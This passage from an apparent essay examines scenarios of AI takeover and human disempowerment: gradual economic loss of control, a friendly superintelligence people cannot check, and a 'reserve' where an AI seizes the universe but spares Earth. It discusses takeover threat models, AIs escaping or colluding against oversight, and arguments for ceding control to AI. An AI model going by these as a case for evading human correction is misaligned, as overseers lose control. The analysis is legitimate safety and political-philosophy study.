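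Ownership also differs between countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which robots and AI take over work, to test which taxes could reach the resulting profits. The model separates the ordinary return on robots from the profits on AI, which foreign companies hold and can move. A country that owns the AI mainly faces inequality at home, which it can address with progressive taxes and wealth taxes. A country that imports the AI loses part of its tax base, and ownership of its capital gradually moves abroad, where a tax on its own residents' wealth can't reach it. Wossnig compares policies under different conditions and does not forecast. Even so, the model shows that human ownership of the machines could exclude people in many countries.

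None of this explains how humans as a whole could lose ownership. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replying to comments on Mowshowitz's review, compared humans to monkeys who have human representatives and own index funds. The monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Their representatives are loyal but can't always make money as well as humans who work only for themselves. The monkeys' share of the wealth shrinks, rising bids and taxes eventually force them to sell the forest, and then the rent bankrupts them.

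Compound growth makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth, and AI-run organisations that no person really controls own the other 10 per cent. The organisations reinvest everything and grow by 20 per cent a year. People spend some of their returns on living, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent. After 50 years the ratio of people's wealth to the organisations' is

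9 × (1.15 / 1.20)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.07

so people own about 52 per cent. After 100 years they own about 11 per cent. They would be over a thousand times richer after the first 50 years, and yet they would be losing influence the whole time.

The most doubtful number in this example is the first 10 per cent. Somebody would have to give those organisations away or lose practical control of them. Mowshowitz thinks this will happen often, because an AI that is free to pursue a goal will do better than one whose owner keeps interfering. But people don't usually give up valuable property just because it would grow faster without them.

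### Whether loyal AI assistants would be enough

People might not need to understand the economy themselves if each of them had an AI that understood it and served only them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, goes further and argues that refusing to hand over control to AI that shares people's goals could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent and such an AI might give them more effective control over their situation. The critique estimates that risks of this kind are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

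Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that states and corporations have goals too. In his illustration, people hold 60 per cent of the influence in the world, and corporations and states hold 20 per cent each. Suppose AI then doubles people's influence but multiplies that of corporations and states by six, because they can use AI in every job and no longer depend on employees who might object. People's share falls from 60 per cent to 120 / (120 + 240), or one third, even though every assistant is perfectly loyal.

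That calculation treats states and corporations as unconnected to people. If voters and shareholders still direct them, their influence is partly people's own. The reply therefore works only if people have already begun to lose control of the institutions that are supposed to serve them, which the tax example is meant to explain.

Loyal assistants might also fail to solve problems that need cooperation. The author who described the monkeys asked whether several small states in an arms race could stop it if each had an AI diplomat. The AI diplomats might reach an agreement that human diplomats had missed. Or the cleverer ones might rush to commit themselves to threats, and the weaker states might refuse any deal for fear of losing power later. He was unsure which would happen, and said his view depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together.

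Another commenter thought AI would prevent the problem if it worked as an extension of its user, like artificial legs, rather than as an independent agent, like somebody who carries the user around. The commenter admitted that this was still a concept and far from a technical plan. Such an AI would solve the problem in Cotra's story, because the child could make the decisions himself, but it would not by itself stop an arms race between two people who each had one.

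### Voters, strikers and the claim of permanence

Even if loyal assistants weren't enough, people who saw their lives getting worse could vote for change, and large majorities can usually get laws passed on matters they care about. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may find it hard to coordinate because companies and governments would use AI to influence them. They add that any country or company that held back on AI would fall behind. They explain why resistance would be difficult, but say much less about what would happen if people tried.

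Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this the centre of his criticism. He says the scenario contains feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People appear as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that AI-enhanced security forces would keep it under control.

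Jedlička's examples show that people would probably resist, but they give less reason to think the resistance would succeed. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more power because studios still needed them. In the tax example, the strike works only while wages bring in most of the revenue, so people would have to act before that changes.

The same difficulty applies to the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could respond to problems as they emerge. They could do so if the harm became obvious while they still had leverage, but the early stages may look like good news because output rises, services get cheaper, and the state has more money for hospitals.

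Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. They add that people could keep formal authority after losing the influence that should go with it. For example, a parliament might still meet and pass laws but be unable in practice to change what the machines did. To show that the loss was permanent, one would have to show that the parliament couldn't regain that ability, even with a determined public behind it.

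Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such repairs to be hard. People who regained power from their rulers in the past, as in the colonies, could often withdraw labour that the rulers needed, and this option would be gone. Other routes might remain, such as help from AI systems that still serve people. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and are adopting AI under different rules. A region where people kept control might help others recover it, but it might also fall behind economically and lose the ability to defend itself. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose a great deal of influence, but a much weaker case that they could never get it back.

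### Whether people would die

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction. People need land, energy and clean water, and those without money or political influence may be unable to keep them. In the example of the two growth rates, if the price of land rose in step with total wealth, people could buy only 57 per cent as much land after 50 years as at the start, and about an eighth as much after 100 years. They could still buy vastly more of most other things. Those who owned nothing would be in danger much sooner. Industrial expansion could also make the planet unlivable if nobody had the power to limit it.

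But people could survive this process. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people who remain numerous and materially prosperous after permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. The rich state in the tax example could feed everybody for a small part of its revenue. It has less reason to do so, but habit, law or sympathy among the people and AI systems that run it might lead it to do so anyway. Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long. A commenter on his review found it hard to imagine ordinary humans ending up as anything more than housecats, living among much more powerful creatures and mostly cared for.

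Even some pessimists expect a gap between losing control and dying. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as davidad, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away but extinction was ten to twenty, because robotics is difficult and machines would depend on human labor for longer. People might therefore live for years after losing control, without having noticed a particular day when it happened.

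Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example of powerlessness without an intention to harm. In most of the earlier cases, an AI takes what people need or defeats them because they are in its way. Here the AI systems may do exactly what their users ask. The shipping company wants to keep its customers, the finance minister wants a balanced budget, and the citizen wants good advice. If people eventually starved because they couldn't afford land, their deaths would be a side effect of choices that seemed reasonable at the time. The example is less clear if people resist and a government turns AI-run security forces on them, because someone would then be choosing to harm them.

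## A friendly superintelligence that people could not resist

Gradual disempowerment could leave people unable to afford land or food, so it is hard to tell how much of its badness comes from the loss of control itself. Testing the value claim, that losing control is bad even if everyone survives, requires a case without that danger. Suppose developers build a superintelligence that cares a great deal about people and looks after them well, but nobody could stop it if that changed.

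Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, hopes for something like this. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He imagines "AI mothers", most of which would keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. According to 21stCenTech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"*, he prefers them to AI assistants and says that people can fire an assistant but, thankfully, not their mother.

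TechCentral.ie reports two objections to this. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, and that simulated caring might not last once incentives changed. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". A perfectly reliable AI mother would largely answer Thagard's objection but not Li's. Sparrow had already developed a version of Li's objection in 2023.

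### Why a kind owner's pet is unfree

Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark that people might survive as the computers' pets. Most writers who fear superintelligence ask how to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks they have overlooked what is wrong with being a pet. A dog's owner may adore it and let it roam the house, but the dog can run and play only as long as the owner allows.

Sparrow explains why this matters using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Bales's definition of domination also draws on. Pettit revived the idea, from the Roman republic, that a person is unfree if he has a master. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still counted this slave as unfree, even though he could do almost anything he liked.

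In a 1997 book that Sparrow quotes, Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit (2026) says in *Domination and Subordination* that a person can interfere with someone's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The choices that matter most are what he calls basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts.

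In the 1997 book, power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and nothing forces the holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Such power need not be random or unreasonable. Pettit now defines "arbitrary" simply as "unchecked". His example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers speak freely, but only with the employer's permission. By contrast, when a properly democratic government taxes people, it interferes with them but doesn't dominate them, because they have some control over it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, likewise holds that freedom requires more than going through life unimpeded.

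A friendly superintelligence seems to meet all three conditions. It could interfere with almost any choice a person might make, and nothing outside it would force it to consider what people wanted.

### Three objections that Sparrow considers

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over people would be arbitrary even if it acted only in their interests. A benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because the dictator chooses to serve people's interests and could choose to stop. On Pettit's account, power is compatible with freedom only if the people it affects can effectively contest decisions that don't serve them. This holds even if the AI understands their interests better than they do, since Pettit regards overriding someone's view of their own good as a prime example of domination.

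Sparrow sees something in the suggestion that the AI could consult people first and then carry out their decisions as a civil service does, since people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power has to be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must listen to arguments and that people can stop them if the arguments fail to convince them. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. People could not force a superintelligence to obey them, even if it held a referendum every week and obeyed every result.

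The hardest objection concerns an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes this AI from one that cannot harm them. The first could still "eat" people if it wanted to, so he thinks they would still be subject to its will. He admits that this stretches ordinary ideas about freedom and possibility to their limits. An AI whose design made it impossible to act against humanity's interests would leave people free. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with such a limit would count as an agent.

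A permanent limit would also be dangerous, because the AI's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own idea of them. If engineers in 1850 had built an AI with their idea of a good life, it might still be steering women away from universities.

### The eyeball test

Pettit has a rough check for domination that he calls the eyeball test. In a free society, citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, because nobody has arbitrary power over anybody else. Some may be much richer than others, but the poor don't have to grovel.

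Sparrow thinks people would fail this test even with a friendly superintelligence. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and people would have a similar reason to please the AI, in case it turned against them. They would also find it harder to plan if they had to keep wondering how the AI would react. He says anyone who has depended on a powerful person's whims, as many women and employees have, will recognise the situation.

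People could fail the test even if they felt at ease with the AI or adored it. Sparrow treats the test as a measure of whether people feel dominated, and assumes that their feelings are usually accurate, but in Pettit's 2026 paper what counts is whether they have good reason for fear or deference. A timid person may cower before an equal, and a defiant slave may stare down his master, but neither changes who has power over whom. People may even discover years later that someone had this power over them.

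The result is less clear if the AI is certain to stay kind, because people would then gain nothing by flattering it and would have little reason to fear it. Pettit accepts that people can pass the test without complete legal protection. For instance, the rich may hold back from using some of their powers because they care about keeping other people's respect. This would restrain a superintelligence only if it happened to care about people's respect too, and people would then be relying on its character again.

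### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. Luck thinks a lot depends on whether Wozniak or Sparrow is right. People board planes because the best outcome is a safe arrival, and a crash is unlikely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without considering the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence is the best that people can hope for, and that life is bad, they don't need to work out how likely the worse outcomes are.

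Luck sets out Sparrow's argument like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne defines as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being. Such a being would know which action was best and have no irrational impulses to stop it from taking that action, so it would also be perfectly good. It may never have intervened in the world, but it could. If Sparrow's reasoning holds, people should not want this God to exist either. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find that hard to accept.

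Luck looks for a difference between God and the AI that would block the comparison, and tries four:

- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but people would have no control over the interference, and Sparrow said the same of the AI.
- **Consultation.** God might ask people before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disliked the result.
- **Inability to want evil.** A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, yet people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. Most people couldn't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. If this is right, Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with built-in limits would be an agent is weaker than it looked.
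- **The eyeball test.** People are even less equal to God than to a superintelligence.

Luck concludes that none of these differences helps. A republican could accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God. A better reply may be that Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and could get it wrong. Sparrow makes an exception for a being that could not act against humanity's interests. God nearly qualifies, but the best action overall might sometimes be bad for humanity. Someone could therefore want God to exist and still not want the AI, because God is more reliable. However, this reply turns Sparrow's objection into one about risk, when Sparrow's claim was that the power itself is objectionable, no matter how reliably its holder behaves.

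Luck also quotes a passage from Pettit's 1997 book in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he describes. Luck suggests that Pettit may therefore be more open to rule by machines than Sparrow is, but acknowledges that the line may be only a figure of speech. Pettit was discussing how hard it is for people to hold power without abusing it, so the passage is weak evidence of his view of an AI that nobody could remove.

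### Optimal freedom

Luck himself responds by weakening the first premise. He compares two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technology that makes them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against people's interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something is still able to interfere for the right reasons.

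He finds some support for this in family life. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because children could not otherwise have adequate care and intimacy, but that parents should choose the least dominating arrangement available. Luck points out that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, and a court can take them away from an abusive parent, whereas people in a superintelligence's care would never catch up with it, and there would be no authority above it. Hinton's comparison has the same problem, because the law can restrain a mother even though nobody can fire her.

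The story about aliens shows that some things matter more than humanity's freedom, but it is a weaker objection to Sparrow than it seems. In the first future people dominate everyone else, so a republican who counted the aliens' freedom could also prefer the second future. An AI would also need power over only one kind of decision to stop the attack, whereas the AI in the story presumably has power over all of them. Luck himself notes that domination comes in degrees. An AI that could only disable interstellar weapons would take far less freedom from people than one that could also stop them from marrying or changing jobs.

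The two philosophers agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow allows that people might have good reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, and Luck agrees that they would lose freedom. They disagree about what would justify that loss. Sparrow thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" and suspects that writers funded by powerful companies and investors have a motive to overlook the loss of freedom. Luck would accept a dominator that tried to give people as much freedom as it rightly could, but he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would do this.

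### Does the mere ability to interfere make people unfree?

Some philosophers reject Pettit's account altogether. On what they call the pure negative view, which Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them from doing it, so power that nobody uses does not reduce their freedom. Someone with this view would say that people under a friendly superintelligence are free to do whatever it lets them do, which might be more than they can do now.

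They could still worry about what it would do later. Suppose there were a 1 per cent chance in each decade that the AI would stop being friendly. The chance that it would turn at some point in a thousand years would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so people would probably lose their freedom eventually even in the negative sense. The two views give different answers only if the chance of a change is close to zero.

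An AI that people welcome poses another problem for Pettit. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that his reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they believe it is in their best interests. If he conceded this, a superintelligence could rule contented people without making them unfree, and it might be very good at making them contented.

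Pettit's paper replies to a 2023 book by Niko Kolodny, who thinks people object to masters and despots mainly because they object to being inferior to another person. In his view, inferiority can exist only between individual human beings, and it depends on how they treat each other and what they feel. A superintelligence isn't a human being, so on this view it might not make anyone inferior, although the people who ran it could. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, but he thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable.

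He also argues that Pettit's standard makes everybody unfree. Any citizen's neighbours could overpower her if they all joined forces. If the mere possibility of interference makes her unfree, she is unfree already, and a superintelligence would not change that.

Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone whenever it likes from the possibility *that* such an agent will come to exist, and says that only the first is domination. The neighbours have no shared plan for attacking the woman and no reason to expect one another's support, so no agent has power over her yet. If she walked into a café full of racists who each knew that the others would back them up, they would have power over her. The possibility that her neighbours will unite against her should worry her only to the extent that it is likely, but an agent that already has power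 over her is objectionable however unlikely it is to use it.

This reply protects Pettit's account of ordinary life and strengthens the case against a single superintelligence, which would be an actual agent and would presumably know what it could do. But the distinction also limits what the argument covers. While people can still switch off a system, the concern should depend on how likely it is to become dominating. Gradual disempowerment might involve no domination by AI at all if no agent, human or artificial, could steer the process.

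The hardest case for Pettit is still an AI that is certain never to turn on people. It is difficult to say what people would lose under such an AI, beyond some loss of standing. Sean Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, as Stone summarises it, suggests one answer, that rule by a wiser AI would deny peoples the chance to achieve something morally good together. That objection doesn't depend on Pettit's view of freedom. But nobody knows how to build an AI that is certain to stay friendly, and if an AI might change, the ordinary fear of harm also supports Sparrow's argument.

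### A state that citizens could not overthrow

Few citizens could defeat a modern army. If freedom depends on the ability to overthrow the government, as some of Sparrow's wording suggests, then many people who think they are free are not. Kolodny describes the state's power over its citizens as "vastly superior, final and inescapable".

Pettit answers that citizens can check a state by means other than revolt. He considers three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens: to keep them inside its borders, to single out individuals, and to make whatever general laws it likes. Citizens can limit the first by upholding a constitution that lets them leave, and the second through the rule of law and independent courts. They can contest the third through elections, lawsuits and protests. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether this is enough. If the state decides to build a prison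 near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and would have been the same without any hostility towards her.

A state can be much stronger than its citizens without dominating them if it passes this test, but a dictatorship that fails it dominates them even if the dictator is kind. A friendly superintelligence would be an extreme version of that familiar kind of rule. Sparrow's argument needs only the claim that people would have no effective control over the AI, so it doesn't depend on the claim about overthrowing governments.

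Voters can control an army that they couldn't defeat in a fight, but only because enough soldiers and officials accept the result of an election. If a defeated president refused to leave, they could stop obeying him. Dictators depend on other people too, but Pettit points out that a despot's subjects can't simply withdraw their support, since each would need to expect the others to do the same. They might still find a way to coordinate one day. If a superintelligence needed nobody's help, people would have little power over it even if they all agreed to stop helping.

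### Courts, built-in limits and rival AIs

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether institutions could solve this problem. He imagines a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job, which is limited to a task such as checking that countries keep to their treaties. Human institutions have the legal power to override or dissolve it, and must regularly decide whether to renew its authority.

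Rost compares a friendly superintelligence with a central bank, which most politicians understand less well than its bankers do. The bank publishes minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians choose the governor's successor. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. But all three depend on outsiders who can tell whether the bank is doing well. Rost argues that if nobody could judge a superintelligence's work, the checks would all fail at once. A court would have the same difficulty recognising when the AI had exceeded its powers, and would then need to enforce its ruling. Rost says that a formal right to override the AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice.

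People might also voluntarily remove the limits on the AI's task little by little, as in gradual disempowerment. If the AI handled treaties well, legislatures might lawfully ask it to handle trade disputes, and then banking crises.

Better tools for reading an AI's reasoning could help the courts. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which research may reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Even in the first case, a judge who understood exactly what the AI was doing might be unable to stop it.

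Perhaps the AI could accept limits it was able to escape. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, and he dealt with it in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people whose opinion mattered to him and who could have made trouble for him if he had stayed in power. Rost suggests that a superintelligence might accept correction because it valued doing so, or because it concluded that keeping people's trust would help it govern. In both cases people would still depend on its goodwill. Pettit makes a similar point about Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has power over her by law and custom, and he would still dominate her even if he felt only goodwill towards her and regretted having this power.

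The alternative is a limit that holds however clever the AI is. Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated one for systems at this level. If somebody did, its effect on people's freedom would depend on who could operate it. A switch that people could always use would give them a check on the AI. A fixed rule that nobody could change might protect them from some harms, but it would give them no say in anything the rule allowed. If people could control the AI only because it was too weak to escape, it would not be the irresistible superintelligence Sparrow had in mind.

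Rost concludes that any workable arrangement would probably need several AIs to check one another, and that the problem of domination also calls for new political theory. Pettit's theory gives a fairly clear verdict on a superintelligence that people can't control, but it lacks a solution. Its usual remedy is to reform the institution, which doesn't address the gap in ability between people and the AI that causes the problem.

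Several AIs would at least make harm less likely. Suppose that there are three, that any two can restrain the third, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning against people. The chance that two or more turn is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single AI. Much of this gain would disappear if the same company trained all three in the same way, since they might then turn together.

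But the arrangement wouldn't by itself give people any control, since the AIs could still agree to divide everything among themselves. People themselves could check the AIs' power only if at least one of the AIs answered to them, and they would then need a way to make it obey.

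## If people survive but no longer decide the future

A friendly superintelligence would at least want people to have a good future. Suppose instead that an AI with goals unlike ours seizes power, but cares just enough about people to leave them the Earth. Everyone alive stays safe and has enough to eat. People raise children, run their towns and vote on schools and roads. They can never leave the planet or build anything that might threaten the AI, which uses the rest of the reachable universe for its own purposes. This report calls the outcome "the reserve" because people would live much like mountain gorillas in a well-protected wildlife reserve.

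The value claim is that losing control is bad even if everyone survives. It implies that something has gone wrong in this scenario, though someone who counts only deaths would see no catastrophe. It doesn't establish how bad the loss is or who suffers it.

### Carlsmith's sixth premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out an argument with six premises. The first five cover the steps from developing AI systems that make plans and outperform people at tasks that bring power, to such systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity by 2070. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The reserve tests only the sixth premise, because the people in it are disempowered but alive.

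Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gives the sixth premise a probability of 95 per cent, though he admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. Including the premise at that probability lowers the result only from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent, but a probability of 50 per cent would lower it to 2.7 per cent.

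The 95 per cent also covers worlds in which the AI kills everyone. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, and extinction certainly counts as an existential catastrophe, then the probability x for worlds with survivors must satisfy

0.25 + 0.75x = 0.95

which makes x about 93 per cent. That is a confident view of outcomes like the reserve, given how briefly Carlsmith defends it.

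Carlsmith limits the premise to disempowerment that people did not intend. He writes that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be the right path, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. If everyone understood the reserve and voted for it, the premise would not cover it, even though life on Earth would be the same and the AI would do the same things with the stars. So he worries about who makes the choice as well as how the future turns out.

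### How much potential the reserve destroys

Carlsmith bases his idea of an existential catastrophe on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which doesn't mention death. Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* had already listed permanent enslavement alongside genocide as a disaster that a people cannot recover from. Bostrom classed a worldwide "dark age" as something humanity could endure, provided it ended. By the same reasoning, if the AI kept people in a reserve for 500 years and then gave them back their power and most of the stars, that would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

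How much value a permanent reserve destroys depends partly on whether value grows with the number of good lives. The reachable universe in the earlier example has a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. If people would eventually have settled one star in a million, and each of those stars could support as many people as the Sun does, the reserve leaves them with one home like Earth instead of a hundred trillion. Anyone who thinks that twice as many good lives are twice as good will conclude that practically all the value is lost. But someone who mainly wants there to be people who love one another, make music and discover things may think that most of what matters has survived.

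Ord suggests measuring potential by the best future still open to humanity, though he deliberately leaves the exact measure unsettled. Carlsmith points out that after a takeover the AI could still choose to fill the universe with flourishing people, in the sense that a person standing at a window could choose to jump out. If that makes such a future "open", the reserve has destroyed no potential. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but some versions oddly imply that merely discovering the universe is smaller than people thought would be an existential catastrophe.

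Probabilities still help to show what the sixth premise assumes. The numbers in the table are invented. The best possible use of the universe scores 100, and life on Earth scores zero because one planet is such a small part of the total.

| Expected value if people keep control | Expected value of what the AI does | Effect of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Loses 50, which is everything |
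| 5 | 0 | Loses 5, which is everything |
| 50 | 25 | Loses 25, which is half |
| 5 | 25 | Gains 20 |

If the AI does nothing of value with the stars, its takeover destroys all the expected value, however badly people would have used them. Someone who is pessimistic about people will expect a smaller loss in absolute terms, but to reject the premise they must also think the AI would use the stars fairly well.

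The fragility of value, which Soares cites, makes this harder to judge. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the far future, considers the idea that the future's value is a product of many factors, so that getting a few wrong ruins the whole. He observes that if this is true, any attempt to improve the future will still leave several factors wrong and end in extreme failure. He was discussing such attempts in general, but the point also applies to human control. If there were ten factors and people got each one half right, they would achieve 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the possible value. An AI might do far worse than that, and the universe would still lose only about a thousandth of its possible value. If value is less fragile, people would do better, but the AI might too.

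### What Soares and his critics think people care about

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that he hadn't thought much about whether humanity was more likely to end up in an alien zoo, on a spare asteroid or extinct, because this mattered little to him compared with what happened to the universe's resources. He was mostly focused on "making the future of the physical universe wonderful". One reader thought this changed the subject from arguing that AI would kill people to arguing that the outcome would be pretty bad even if it didn't.

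Another critic objected more strongly, writing that most people care a lot more about whether AI will kill them, their families and their society than about who controls the universe. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone was nearly certain to die. If that was false, the critic argued, repeating it would be deceptive, because it could frighten people who cared less about distant galaxies into worrying more about AI. Climate activists, similarly, should not say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill every human. The critic added that Soares had a particular reason to check the claim about AI carefully, since it persuaded people to do what he wanted for other reasons.

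Soares did not accept that he had misled anyone. He said every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he meant that it would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. The two therefore accepted much the same standard of honesty but disagreed about how likely humanity was to survive.

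The critic replied that he had a similar outcome in mind, but that people need not be confined or technologically backward, because an AI could avoid both using few of its resources. An AI that controlled a billion galaxies could give people a billionth of them, and they would have a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Soares would presumably still regard this as a disaster, though many people might think it more than enough.

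Soares also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He accepted that many say so when asked, but guessed that they would change their minds on reflection. One test is to imagine that the AI lets everyone in the reserve live a long, comfortable life but prevents any more births. It kills nobody, yet within about 120 years there are no humans left. Greenblatt's definition would count this as extinction. Many people would probably find this terrible, including some who don't want children themselves. That would partly support Soares, but someone can want humanity to continue without wanting it to own a billion galaxies.

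There is not much evidence to settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, has noted that relatively little research exists on how much people value different possible futures.

The disagreement may make little difference to what people should do. Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of humanity or 90 per cent. He adds that survivors would still be disempowered, and that the future would probably be much less good. Christiano likewise thought the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. If the chance of a takeover is one in ten, Greenblatt's two figures imply 200 million and 720 million expected deaths, and either would justify great effort to prevent a takeover.

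But accuracy matters more if nearly everyone is likely to survive. Someone who cares only about deaths has no reason to oppose a takeover once convinced that it would lead to the reserve, and a warning that mentions only death would not give them one.

### Could an AI be a worthy successor?

People generally accept that their grandchildren will inherit the world and run it by values that would have shocked earlier generations. Some think AI could succeed humanity in a similar way. Ord's definition allows for this, because his "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. If the AI in the reserve is one of these, its spread across the galaxies could count as humanity fulfilling its potential.

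One version of this view is that the AI's life would be worth as much as ours, and another is that its values would be. Either could be true without the other. An AI that took great pleasure in paperclips might have a wonderful life but worthless values, while one that felt nothing might fill the universe with happy creatures. The number of conscious minds also matters. A single mind that controlled every galaxy might add only one good life to those on Earth, but if it worked through trillions of separate conscious copies, there could be far more happiness beyond Earth than on it. Nobody yet knows how to tell which systems would be conscious, though, and there might be no happiness beyond Earth at all.

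Carlsmith is not convinced by the hope that all sufficiently intelligent agents will come to share the same values because those values are right. If people programmed an AI to try to lose at chess, greater intelligence would not make it see that it ought to win, or that it ought to relieve poverty. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis leaves some room for hope, because it concerns only what is possible in principle, and some goals might be much more common than others in practice. Intelligent agents might also be kind because cooperation benefits them. But this depends on how much power others have, and Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on it when the AI is much more powerful than people.

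The takeover is some evidence about the AI's values. In the reserve example, the AI took nearly everything from people who had not agreed to it. Good successors would usually avoid doing that, though they might do it if they cared only about producing the best results. Shulman argues that most kinds of utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, would call for something ruinous to almost everyone alive if a believer had unchecked power. For instance, such a utilitarian might take the resources living things need to survive and use them to produce more pleasure. Shulman says that ordinary morality also includes ways of living alongside people who value different things. An AI could therefore have a defensible idea of what is good and still be a terrible successor, one that might consider even leaving Earth to humans wasteful.

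Someone who is unsure about all this has a reason to want people to stay in control for now. People could hand over power later, once they understood AI minds better, but in the reserve they could never take it back. At the rate assumed earlier, waiting a century would also put only a hundred-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The argument assumes that people would use the century to learn something, and they might also spend it mistreating conscious machines.

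### Human cruelty and ordinary powerlessness

Human control has been very bad for some of those under it. People kill tens of billions of farm animals every year, many after short and miserable lives. AI systems could become victims too. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently sophisticated ones might have just claims to political rights, and that insensitive efforts to train or contain them could seriously harm them. He worries that people could lose control before they are mature enough to choose wisely, but he says explicitly that he is not defending a deep human right to power over AI.

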